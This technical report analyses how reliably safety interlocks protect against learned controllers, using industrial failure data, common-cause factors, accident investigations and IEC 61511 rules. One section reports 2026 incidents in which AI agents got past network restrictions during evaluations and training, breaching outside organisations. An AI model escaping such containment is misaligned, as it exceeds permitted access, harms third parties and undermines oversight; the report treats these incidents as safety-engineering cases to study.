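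| Sensor | Dangerous failures per million hours | Of these, hidden until a test or demand | Safe failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Level | 6.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Temperature | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Flow | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

A level sensor, which measures the height of liquid in a tank, has a safe failure about once in 27 years. A plant with 100 of these sensors, each able to shut it down by itself, could expect them to cause up to three or four false trips a year.

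The average hidden failure rate for level sensors is between 1.5 and 2.4 per million hours with 90% confidence, based on 57 failures among 542 devices. Rates at individual plants vary much more widely, and the two facilities with the most failures had rates of 1.3 and 3.6. The average is about twice the figure in the 2013 edition. Ottermo and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to better data and to the difficulty of measuring level. Some sensors, for example, assume an average liquid density and give wrong readings when the density changes.

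Reported failure rates also depend on which failures analysts exclude. From one facility's data, they left out seven common-cause or repeated failures of displacer sensors, which measure level with a partly submerged weight. Including them would have raised the failure rate for displacer sensors across all facilities from 0.7 to 2.4 per million hours. Engineers can account for shared causes separately with a beta factor, but the handbook's factor for level sensors treats only 10% of the remaining failures as shared.

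The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) lists failure rates for logic units and valves for use in design. Most of them come from the 2013 edition of SINTEF's handbook.

| Part | Hidden dangerous failures per million hours | pfd with a yearly test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industrial programmable controller | 5.0 | 0.021 |
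| Programmable safety controller | 0.80 | 0.0035 |
| Hard-wired logic | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Shutdown valve with its actuator | 1.9 | 0.0083 |
| Pilot valve that operates the shutdown valve | 0.6 | 0.0026 |

By these figures, hard-wired logic has about an eighth as many hidden failures as a programmable safety controller. The logic figures are the least certain, because Ottermo and colleagues had little operating experience to draw on and relied heavily on expert judgement. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, found that plants often recorded failures of the logic unit's input and output cards as sensor or valve failures. None of the six facilities they studied had a proper labelling system for logic parts.

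A furnace trip with one temperature sensor (at the guideline's rate of 0.3), one programmable safety controller, one shutdown valve and one pilot valve would have 3.6 hidden failures per million hours. With a yearly test, its pfd would be about 0.016 (SIL 1), compared with 0.0088 (SIL 2) for the invented rates used earlier.

Even the listed rate of 1.9 failures per million hours may be too low for the valve. Hauge and colleagues recorded 279 hidden failures of shutdown valves in 25.2 million hours of operation, or about 11 per million hours. Pressure relief valves and fire dampers at the same six facilities failed at close to their listed rates, so the facilities were not unusually bad in general. Many of the extra failures were valves that closed too slowly, which made up 153 of the 266 failures whose type is given. Another 100 were valves that failed to move as required, and 13 were leaks.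 The failures to move alone come to about four per million hours, twice the listed rate.

An interlock with the right limit can still fail to prevent damage if its valve closes too slowly. In the earlier furnace calculation, the interlock had to trip at 875 degrees because the valve took five seconds to close and the furnace could heat up by 15 degrees per second. If the valve takes eight seconds, the temperature can reach 995 degrees, and damage begins at 950.

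### Beta factors assumed and measured

Designers in the Norwegian industry had long used beta factors of 5% to 7%, based largely on expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge and colleagues checked these values against about 12,000 maintenance notices from the six facilities.

| Equipment | Hidden failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Beta in the 2013 handbook | Beta suggested after the review |
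|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 in 12 events | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 in 4 events | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure relief valves | 148 | 32 in 11 events | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 in 6 events | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 in 5 events | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 in 8 events | 7% | 15% |
| Process sensors | 112 | 32 in 9 events | 6% | 15% |

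The suggested values are two to four times the old ones and exceed the 10% maximum that the IEC 61508 checklist can produce for sensors and valves. For the two-channel furnace trip, raising beta from 5% to 12% increases the pfd from 5.3×10⁻⁴ to 1.1×10⁻³, which moves the trip from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

Beta for shutdown valves also varied widely between plants, from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. At 40%, the furnace's pfd would be 3.5×10⁻³, so the second channel would make the trip only 2.5 times as reliable as a single channel. A plant's own records, if it has enough of them, are therefore a much better guide than an industry average.

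The 2021 handbook gives 10% for level sensors, which is below the 15% suggested in 2015 but still well above the 6% that designers used before the review. The changes show that these figures are still unsettled.

### How a common-cause event is identified

Hauge and colleagues counted a common-cause event when two or more devices of the same type failed from the same root cause and staff found the failures in the same test or at about the same time. The devices did not have to back each other up, so two blowdown valves on neighbouring sections of a plant counted if they failed together. This makes some sense because a fire may require both valves, but it can exaggerate how often a redundant pair fails.

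There are several ways to turn the events into a beta factor, and they give quite different answers. The review found 54 hidden failures of level sensors. Of these, 41 were single failures and 13 occurred in three events, which affected nine, two and two sensors. The simplest estimate is the share of failures that belonged to an event:

13/54 = 24%.

One large event can dominate that figure. A second method counts every event as if it had disabled exactly two devices, which gives

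(2 × 3) / (41 + 2 × 3) = 13%.

A third method asks how likely a given sensor is to fail when another in its group has failed. If Y is the number of failures in each event, single failures included, and n is the number of sensors in a group, then

beta = Σ Y(Y − 1) / [(n − 1) Σ Y].

Hauge and colleagues did not know the group sizes, so they set n to nine, the size of the largest event, which gives 76/(8 × 54), or 18%. If the groups contained 20 sensors, the same failures would give only 7%, close to the old design value. Hauge and colleagues acknowledge that this method is sensitive to the assumed group size, and they used judgement as well as the formulas to choose the suggested 15%. The evidence that the old values were too low is fairly strong, because the other two methods don't need a group size and also give figures above the old values, but the exact replacement is much less certain.

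Under-reporting can make common-cause failures look much rarer than they are. If maintenance staff had recorded the nine-failure event as nine unrelated failures, the simple estimate would have dropped from 24% to 4/54, or 7%. Hauge and colleagues found many multiple failures that staff had not registered as common-cause events, even when several alarms or successive tests had shown the same fault. Staff often replaced a failed detector with another of the same type, or lubricated a stuck valve until it moved, without looking for the cause.

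At one facility, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test. The same six failed again two years later, and nobody investigated the cause further. Those two events account for 12 of the 23 common-cause failures of dampers.

Under-reporting can make beta look larger or smaller. If technicians fix single stuck valves without reporting them but do report a group of six, the recorded share of common-cause failures will be too high. The review treated failures from one cause as separate when they appeared in different test periods, which makes the recorded share too low.

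### Design faults in the hardware record

Many of the shared failures came from installation and design errors rather than wear. At one or more facilities, installers had fitted 11 valves that open on loss of power where valves that close were required. Another 19 closed too slowly because of poorly designed hydraulic connections. Hauge and colleagues attribute about 45% of the common-cause problems with shutdown valves to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modification, and 20% to the environment, although they weighted the categories by judgement.

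These are design faults in the sense used throughout, so a measured beta factor mixes them with random hardware failures. Such faults can also let hardware work on one kind of demand and fail on another. All ten emergency valves on one facility's risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, closed at normal pressure but not at low pressure, which was one of the conditions in which they had to close. Four other valves normally closed with help from the pipeline's pressure, and failed to close when staff tested them without it. A record of successful closures at normal pressure would not have revealed either fault.

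A learned controller could cause the same difficulty by changing the pressure at which a valve usually has to close. The handbook failure rate for the valve comes from tests and demands at other plants, which may not resemble the demands under the learned controller.

The Norwegian beta factors also don't show how often one cause disables both the controller and the interlock, because the review looked for shared failures within one type of equipment. It would not count a faulty power supply that jams a control valve and disables a temperature sensor as one event. Hauge and colleagues also deliberately left out failures that spread from one component to another. They describe several shutdown valves that closed too slowly during a fire. The valves shared a hydraulic supply that probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. They say calculations should ideally treat such a supply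 as a separate component instead of including it in beta.

### The US nuclear data

The nuclear industry has studied common-cause failures for longer. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates from data up to 2020. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use alpha factors or a related set of parameters instead of a single beta.

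An alpha factor is the share of failure events that disable a given number of components. Of the 44 failure events among the Norwegian level sensors, 41 disabled one sensor, two disabled two sensors and one disabled nine, which gives alpha factors of 93%, 5% and 2%. Having a separate factor for each number of components is useful for two-out-of-three voting, which a cause can defeat by disabling only two channels.

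More parameters require more data, and common-cause failures are rare even across the whole US industry. The Electric Power Research Institute (2026) examined a newer version of the method, which estimates separate factors for each cause, and found that many of these estimates depend largely on the starting assumptions rather than on recorded failures. The database assigns each event a single cause, although an event such as corrosion in a badly chosen valve may have two. Analysts also have to extrapolate from small groups of components to larger ones. If a fault disables both pumps in a pair, the record doesn't show whether it would have disabled all four in a group of four, so analysts must estimate that.

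### Failures per demand

The rates given so far are in failures per hour, which engineers convert into a pfd by assuming a test interval. For a few machines, industry has tried to measure failures per demand directly. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association reports nine failures to start in 2,597 demands on firewater pumps, a pfd of 0.0035. Diesel engines for these pumps failed to start 15 times in 3,293 demands, a pfd of 0.0046.

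With only nine failures, the pump's true pfd could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.006. The number of demands is also an estimate, because one of the three data sets behind it didn't include demands and the association assumed they were proportional to operating time. If the pumps in that data set started half as often as assumed, the true pfd would be higher. So even for a conventional machine that starts on command, which makes demands easy to recognise, the records don't always include the number of demands.

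### Four learned controllers on real equipment

Not knowing the number of demands on an interlock is a bigger problem when it guards a learned controller, because the demands are harder to recognise and retraining can change them. Four well-known deployments show how little we can infer from safe operation alone.

In 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, announced that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had run a distillation column for 35 consecutive days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column separates liquids by their boiling points, and operators had previously adjusted its valves by hand. In 2023, the companies announced that the plant would adopt the controller permanently after almost a year of trial operation. The fixed safety layer was presumably the plant's existing control system and trips. The announcements focused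 on product quality and energy use, and their main results did not include a count of demands on those trips.

If the column had no accidents in the 35 days, its owner could be 95% confident only that it would have fewer than about 31 a year. A full year without accidents would lower that limit to three. Both limits apply to the controller and the trips together. An accident-free record doesn't show whether the trips prevented many accidents or never had to act.

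In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy. It checked these settings against a list of safety constraints written by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own limits before using them. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to conventional rules. If the same people wrote both sets of limits, the same mistake could appear in both and defeat both checks.

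DeepMind's announcement reported energy savings of about 30% on average after a few months, but did not give the number of refused settings. At one decision every five minutes, the system makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Most are probably harmless, so counting them all as successful demands would make the interlock look far more reliable than the evidence justifies. Even a refused setting counts as a demand only if it would have caused harm.

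The plasma controller at Lausanne ran for much shorter periods. In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network had controlled the shape of the plasma in a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They trained the network in a simulator, then froze it and let it command 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Each plasma in this machine lasts at most about three seconds, so even 1,000 of them would total less than an hour of operation.

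In training, the researchers steered the network away from unsafe regions by penalising it or ending the simulated run. That made violations less likely, but a learned limit is not an interlock. The fixed layer would have been the tokamak's own equipment protection. The experiments were designed to test whether the network could produce the desired plasma shapes, not to measure how often that protection had to act or how often it failed.

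The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software, has the most explicit interlock of the four. Automatic safety trips disconnect the experimental software if the aircraft goes outside set limits, and safety pilots on board can take over. Learned controllers flew it for more than 17 hours in December 2022. In September 2023, one flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA, the US military research agency that ran the programme, reported 21 test flights over the whole period and said the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

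DARPA's account of human takeovers during the dogfights is the closest thing to a published count of interventions, but it doesn't cover automatic trips or other parts of the flights. DARPA also reported that developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The flights therefore tested a series of different controllers, and the combined record doesn't give the interlock's coverage for any one controller.

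None of these announcements gives the numbers of demands, demands the interlock missed, and spurious trips. Fuller logs may exist in technical reports or the operators' files, but the headline figures alone aren't enough to estimate the interlock's pfd.

### What an operator would have to log

Conventional industry is already moving towards better records. *APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a standard digital record for safety devices, with separate sections for demands, failures, proof tests, self-diagnosis and periods when someone bypassed the device. In a pilot project, an operator uses this format to share failure data on selected gas detectors and shutdown valves with SINTEF, so that SINTEF can update its handbook.

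An operator with a learned controller would need those records and several more:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Running hours, controller version and interlock settings | Retraining can change the demand profile, so each version needs its own count. |
| Every demand, identified from sensors that the interlock doesn't use | An interlock may leave no trace of a demand that it fails to notice. |
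| The kind of demand, with speeds, temperatures or distances at the time | The operator can recalculate the pfd when the mix changes. |
| Whether the interlock prevented harm, and how long it took | A response that comes too late is a failure. |
| Every intervention when there was no demand | These are the spurious trips. |
| Every refused proposal, including repeated ones | A controller may keep trying until the interlock accepts an unsafe action. |
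| Human takeovers and the reasons for them | A person who steps in early may prevent a demand or hide a missed one. |
| Proof test results before any cleaning or lubrication | A valve that works after lubrication may have been stuck for months. |
| Periods when the interlock was bypassed | A bypassed interlock gives no protection, even if every part works. |
| The cause of each failure, and whether similar parts or the controller share it | Without this, one common-cause event can look like several independent failures. |

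The second row is the hardest, especially for a vehicle, where engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Operators should keep the raw measurements from before and after each event in case the first classification turns out to be wrong.

Suppose the furnace's owner keeps such a log for a year after retraining the controller, and the trip handles all 40 demands. If the demands were independent, the owner can be 95% confident that the trip's pfd with that controller is below about 0.07. But if only two of the demands were fast overheats, the log provides almost no evidence of how well the trip handles them, because a trip that misses three-quarters of fast overheats would still handle both about one time in 16.

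## Accidents in which the guard failed together with what it guarded

An owner can use a log of demands to estimate how often a trip fails, but can rarely tell from it why the trip and the controller failed on the same occasion. Accident investigators can look for the reason by interviewing staff, reading maintenance records and taking the equipment apart. Official investigators have described such double failures at a British fuel depot, on an Airbus A340 and in a self-driving test car in Arizona.

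Only the test car involved learned components. The other two cases are still relevant to learned controllers because their shared causes of failure don't depend on how the controller chooses its actions. One contractor can neglect both a neural network's sensors and its interlock, just as one contractor neglected both devices at the depot.

### A stuck gauge and a missing padlock

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire with petrol. A gauge and a supervisor together served as the controller. The gauge showed the petrol level on a screen, and the supervisor relied on three alarms driven by that gauge. The guard was a separate high-level switch, set to trip at a higher level than the alarms, that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

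The demand began at 3:05 the next morning, when the gauge stuck. The displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling, so none of the three alarms could sound. The switch didn't act either. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after six. Nobody died, but over 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

*Buncefield*, the report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites in Britain, explains why the switch failed. Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate a full tank, then returning it to horizontal. The lever could also drop below horizontal, because the same model could be set up to detect low levels. That lower position disabled a switch meant to detect high levels. A padlock should have held the lever in place, but staff at Motherwell Control Systems,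 the contractor that installed the switch, didn't fit it, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

The usual formula for probability of failure on demand assumes that a trip is most likely to work just after a proof test. At Buncefield, the test itself could leave the switch disabled. The alarm would sound when the technician raised the lever, so the switch would pass, but the lever could then fall and disable it. More frequent testing would only have created more chances for this mistake.

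The gauge and the switch broke in different ways, and neither failure caused the other, but the same people were responsible for both. Motherwell also maintained the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They recorded only some of these failures, and the operations manager didn't know how often it stuck.

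Staff had also tolerated broken or missing switches. They knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 wasn't working, but they kept using the tank until a replacement switch arrived on 1 July. The neighbouring Tank 911 went without a switch for at least nine months. Over ten years, a nine-month gap alone would add 0.075 to a switch's average pfd, whereas the Norwegian failure rate for level sensors gives an average pfd of about 0.008 with a yearly test.

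The COMAH Competent Authority also found that each device's failings had increased the site's reliance on the other. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauge was so unreliable.

At a single tank, a switch with a much worse pfd than anyone realised can explain the accidents almost entirely, without any dependence between gauge and switch. If the switch never works, every overfill is an accident. The dependence appears when an engineer takes averages from many sites. Suppose nine depots in ten are well run, with 0.01 demands a year and a switch pfd of 0.01. The tenth is badly run, with one demand a year and a pfd of 0.5. The average demand rate is 0.109 and the average pfd is 0.059, so multiplying them gives 0.0064 accidents per depot per year. The true average is 0.05, nearly eight times as high, because the depot with the worst gauge also has the worst switch. The same covariance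 makes separately written programs fail together, but there it comes from hard demands rather than badly run sites.

### A backup warning with a condition attached

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 registered G-VATL was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power over the Netherlands. A few minutes later, a second engine began to run down. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but it was in the wrong tanks. The pilots opened the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies, the second engine recovered, and they landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

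*Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007) gives the findings of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The controller was a pair of computers that moved fuel between tanks during the flight. One was the master, and the other was meant to take over if the master's condition deteriorated. Almost eight hours before the first engine lost power, the master's commands stopped reaching the pumps and valves, which created the demand on the guard.

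The guard was a series of warnings that should have prompted the pilots to move the fuel by hand. The master computer also generated these warnings, and its data links to the cockpit warning system had probably failed too. The pilots therefore received none of the warnings in the table.

| Time (UTC) | Fuel left in the tank feeding engine 1 | Warning that should have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Centre tank transfer fault |
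| 21:14 | 14,000 kg | Centre tank transfer fault, again |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Trim tank transfer fault |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Outer tank transfer fault |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel level |

The second computer didn't take over, possibly because earlier faults had left it with a lower health score than the master. A programming error had also disabled an internal check that should have shut off any master computer that failed to send a low-fuel warning.

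The aircraft also had a backup low-fuel signal, produced at somewhere between 704 and 840 kg by separate units that collected data from the tank sensors. But the warning system used this signal only if both fuel computers had failed. One was still sending fuel quantities to the screen, so the system treated it as working and ignored the backup.

A condition like that can prevent two sources from giving conflicting warnings, but it makes the backup depend on someone or something recognising that the main system has failed. Suppose the main warning fails on one low-fuel event in 1,000 and the backup on one in 100, independently. If the backup can always sound, the pilots get no warning on one event in 100,000. If it can sound only after the system recognises the main failure, and the system recognises 90% of them, the probability becomes

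10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.1×10⁻⁴,

which is 11 times as high. A better backup sensor would hardly help, because unrecognised failures account for most of the total.

Barnett recommended that the backup always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the other computers. In September 2006, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2006-0287* addressed a modification to the fuel system and the warning computer on these aircraft.

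The pilots could in principle have caught the problem. They opened the fuel display six times after the transfers stopped, but never for more than about 12 seconds. The fuel total was correct, and nothing required them to check how the fuel was distributed. The simple monitor that Littlewood and Rushby proposed after this incident would have made that check for them, provided it could get its data and sound its alarm without relying on the fuel computers.

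The cause of the master's output failure remains unknown. Both fuel computers passed their bench tests afterwards, and their memories held only the last eight faults of the flight, so later faults had overwritten the earliest. An interlock's log should keep the first faults.

### Three guards in one car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV under automated control struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division was testing the car with an employee in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

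The controller, Uber's driving system, detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

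Volvo's own emergency braking was the closest thing to an independent interlock, because it came from a different manufacturer and had its own sensors. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, so it guarded against the human driver's mistakes but not the experimental controller's. The stated reason was that both companies considered the two systems incompatible, not that the braking raised false alarms. The radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritise between two competing braking commands.

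Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results strongly support leaving the system on, but 3 in 20 can't be taken as its probability of failure on demand, because all 20 variations came from one event, the model assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of the system's pedestrian function.

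The second guard was an emergency routine within Uber's system. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The routine relied on the same classifications and predicted paths as the controller, so the mistakes that created the demand also delayed the guard, which could not start until 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed.

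Besides the one-second delay, Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking without the delay but with this limit would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. Braking without the delay and with the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash would have reduced it to about 23.

The third guard was the operator, who was alone because Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine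 that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. A human guard may become less reliable as the controller improves.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Engineers had needed about nine months to make the guard and the controller work together. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority.

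### From false alarms to missed hazards

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This was a reasonable concern, and the delay filtered out any false alarm that cleared within a second. But it also delayed the response to every real emergency by a second. In Tempe only 1.2 seconds were left, so a measure meant to reduce spurious trips led to a failure on demand.

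After the crash, Uber phased out the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed.

People can also get used to a guard's fault messages. Crews of this A340 model typically saw a fault message from one of the fuel computers on half of their flights, usually because two internal clocks had drifted apart. They reset the computer, and an airline notice said they needn't log a single fault if the reset worked. On the flight to London, the crew could not reset one computer after take-off and weren't especially concerned. Barnett doesn't think these routine faults could have stopped the fuel transfers by themselves, but they did make it harder to notice that the one on the London flight might be different.

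The third possibility is that someone switches the guard off, as one F-16 pilot predicted would happen after a single false pull-up. The effect on the pfd can be large. Suppose that after one false furnace trip in ten, a frustrated operator bypasses the trip and nobody notices until the next yearly test. Each bypass then lasts six months on average. If false trips occur s times a year, this adds

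s × 0.1 × 0.5

to the pfd. The table applies that to the earlier furnace arrangements.

| Arrangement | False trips a year | pfd from hardware | pfd including bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.044 | 8.8×10⁻³ | 1.1×10⁻² |
| Two channels, either can trip | 0.085 | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 4.8×10⁻³ |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.002 | 7.2×10⁻⁴ | 8.2×10⁻⁴ |

The two-channel trip is slightly better than the three-channel one when only hardware is considered, but almost six times worse when bypasses are included. The three-channel trip becomes better once more than about one false trip in 200 leads to a bypass, so a designer who considers only hardware could easily choose the wrong arrangement.

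Retraining can also weaken a fixed interlock by making the controller cause more false trips, which lead to more bypasses and so raise the pfd. The furnace owner can stop bypasses from raising the pfd with an alarm that reports a bypass immediately and a rule that the fuel stays off until someone ends the bypass.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) reached systems outside the test they were undergoing. Here the agent is the controller, the restrictions on its network access are the guard, and a demand occurs when the agent tries to reach something outside the test.

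OpenAI concluded that agents taking part in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

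A misconfigured restriction is a design fault that earlier tests may not reveal. If a less capable agent never tried the route the restriction leaves open, months without an incident show only that the restriction faced no demands.

One contractor or one configuration practice may have been behind several of these incidents. Anthropic's three breaches all involved misconfiguration, which makes a shared practice plausible, but they could equally have come from three unrelated mistakes. If the settings for all three tests came from one template, the breaches would count as a single common-cause event, and correcting the template would fix them all. If three teams made separate mistakes, the company would have a broader problem. To find out, investigators would need to know who wrote each set of restrictions, what they copied, and who checked that the restrictions worked before the test began.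 The same comparison across companies would show whether they shared a supplier. The incidents happened within months of each other, but that isn't enough to establish a shared supplier.

### Accidents without a denominator

Accident reports can prove that a kind of dependence exists. The A340 incident showed that a failing computer can both create a demand and suppress the warning about it. But the reports don't give the number of demands, so three accidents could have come from ten demands or ten million.

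The way investigators choose their cases makes this worse, because a guard that works usually prevents the event that would have been investigated. If the A340's backup warning had sounded, the pilots would probably have moved the fuel by hand and landed in London, leaving little more than an entry in a maintenance log. Nearly every accident report therefore describes a failed guard, even if guards of that type succeed 999 times in 1,000.

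Hindsight also makes shared causes easy to find. One contractor looked after both devices at Buncefield, but if 80% of fuel depots had the same arrangement, an engineer could learn little about how much it raised the risk from finding it at the one that exploded. To estimate that, the engineer would have to compare accident rates at depots with one contractor and depots with two.

Some of the missing numbers may already exist. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode during the roughly 18 months before Tempe. Its operators could press a button marked "Critical" after taking over in a potentially hazardous situation. Comparing the number of those takeovers with the number of crashes that operators failed to prevent would give a first estimate of how often the human guard worked.

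## What safety standards allow an interlock to be credited with

Before a furnace starts, its owner has to decide how far to trust the trip, usually without demand counts, which accident reports leave out. Safety standards therefore limit the reliability the owner may claim for the trip. IEC 61511 adapts the general standard, IEC 61508, for process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Companies often follow these standards voluntarily, but regulators also use them as a benchmark. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* tells the agency's assessors to treat IEC 61511 as an example of accepted good practice.

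### Separating the controller from the trip

IEC 61511 calls a plant's ordinary controls the basic process control system, which would include a learned furnace controller. The current edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), requires the trip to be separate from and independent of a control system that doesn't itself meet the standard, at least enough that the trip's safety isn't compromised. The two may still exchange information.

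A more specific rule forbids the controller and trip from sharing a device if a single failure of that device could both create a demand and disable the trip, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The drifting temperature sensor in the earlier calculation is such a device. Sharing it added 0.0044 accidents a year, so an owner who accepts only one accident in 10,000 years could not justify sharing it.

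Adding a second sensor satisfies the rule on sharing, but the owner must still assess whether common causes of failure are rare enough compared with the reliability the trip needs. IEC gives the example of a control sensor and a trip sensor of the same type, which may fail for the same reason. The assessment can be qualitative, so an engineer may reach a conclusion without estimating the rate of any shared cause.

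The rules are stricter when a plant's safety systems must reduce risk by a factor of more than 10,000. The owner must first look for ways to need less risk reduction, such as fitting burners too small to overheat the furnace. If none works, the owner needs a quantitative assessment that includes the causes of failure the trip shares with other protection layers and with any layer whose failure would create a demand on it.

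### How rarely a controller may be assumed to fail

IEC 61511 does not allow anyone to assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years. The previous edition, IEC (2003), set the same limit. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls this rule probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard.

A continuously operating function with fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 1, so anyone who claims a rate that low for a controller is claiming SIL 1 performance and should have designed the controller to the standard. A learned controller probably can't be designed to it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions. Her reasons include that training data specify a network's behaviour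 only implicitly, and that engineers can't review its code as they would review conventional software.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) cites a narrower passage, which recommends against using AI to correct faults, but also concludes that learned software can't directly meet the standards' requirements. Either way, 10⁻⁵ per hour is in practice the lowest failure rate an owner can claim for a learned controller.

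IEC 61508 has the same floor of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and it requires the owner to support any claimed rate, including 10⁻⁵ itself, with data from operating experience, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database. No database covers a newly trained network. Demonstrating 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence from operation alone takes about 300,000 hours (34 furnace-years) without a dangerous error, and the count restarts after each retraining.

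### The level the furnace trip must meet

Suppose the owner accepts one furnace accident in 10,000 years. The trip's required reliability then depends on how often the controller overheats the furnace.

| Dangerous overheats a year | Worst acceptable trip | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.088 (the floor) | Fails on 1.1×10⁻³ of demands | SIL 2 |
| 0.5 | Fails on 2×10⁻⁴ of demands | SIL 3 |
| 2 | 1.1×10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | SIL 3 |

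The last row uses the high-demand scale because the trip has to act more than once a year. On the low-demand scale, the same furnace would need a risk reduction factor of 20,000, which is high enough to trigger the stricter rules.

A trip can meet the required SIL and still miss the target. The single-channel trip has a pfd of 8.8×10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band but nearly eight times too high for the target in the first row. The two-channel trip's pfd of 5.3×10⁻⁴ is low enough for the first row. It is also in the SIL 3 band that the second row calls for, but at 0.5 overheats a year it would allow 2.7×10⁻⁴ accidents a year, well above the target.

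The owner could close that gap with another protection layer, such as a separate conventional controller that reduces the fuel before the trip has to act. If the extra controller isn't built to IEC 61511, the owner can credit it with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. Lundteigen explains this limit in the same way as the floor, since a larger credit would treat an ordinary controller as equal to a SIL 1 function. With a factor of ten, the trip would need a pfd of only 2×10⁻³, which the two-channel version meets comfortably.

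IEC allows only one such layer when the control system caused the problem, and the layer must be independent of whatever failed. A standby computer that takes over from the main controller doesn't qualify, because the two share parts such as firmware and the switching mechanism. Kenexis makes the same point. A second copy of the learned controller would be a particularly poor candidate, since it would repeat the first one's mistakes.

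The learned controller can itself earn some credit when something else causes the fault. If a surge in gas pressure overheats the furnace and the controller would normally turn down the fuel, the owner may count that response as a protection layer, again for a risk reduction of at most a factor of ten. The owner would need evidence that this version of the controller responds correctly to pressure surges.

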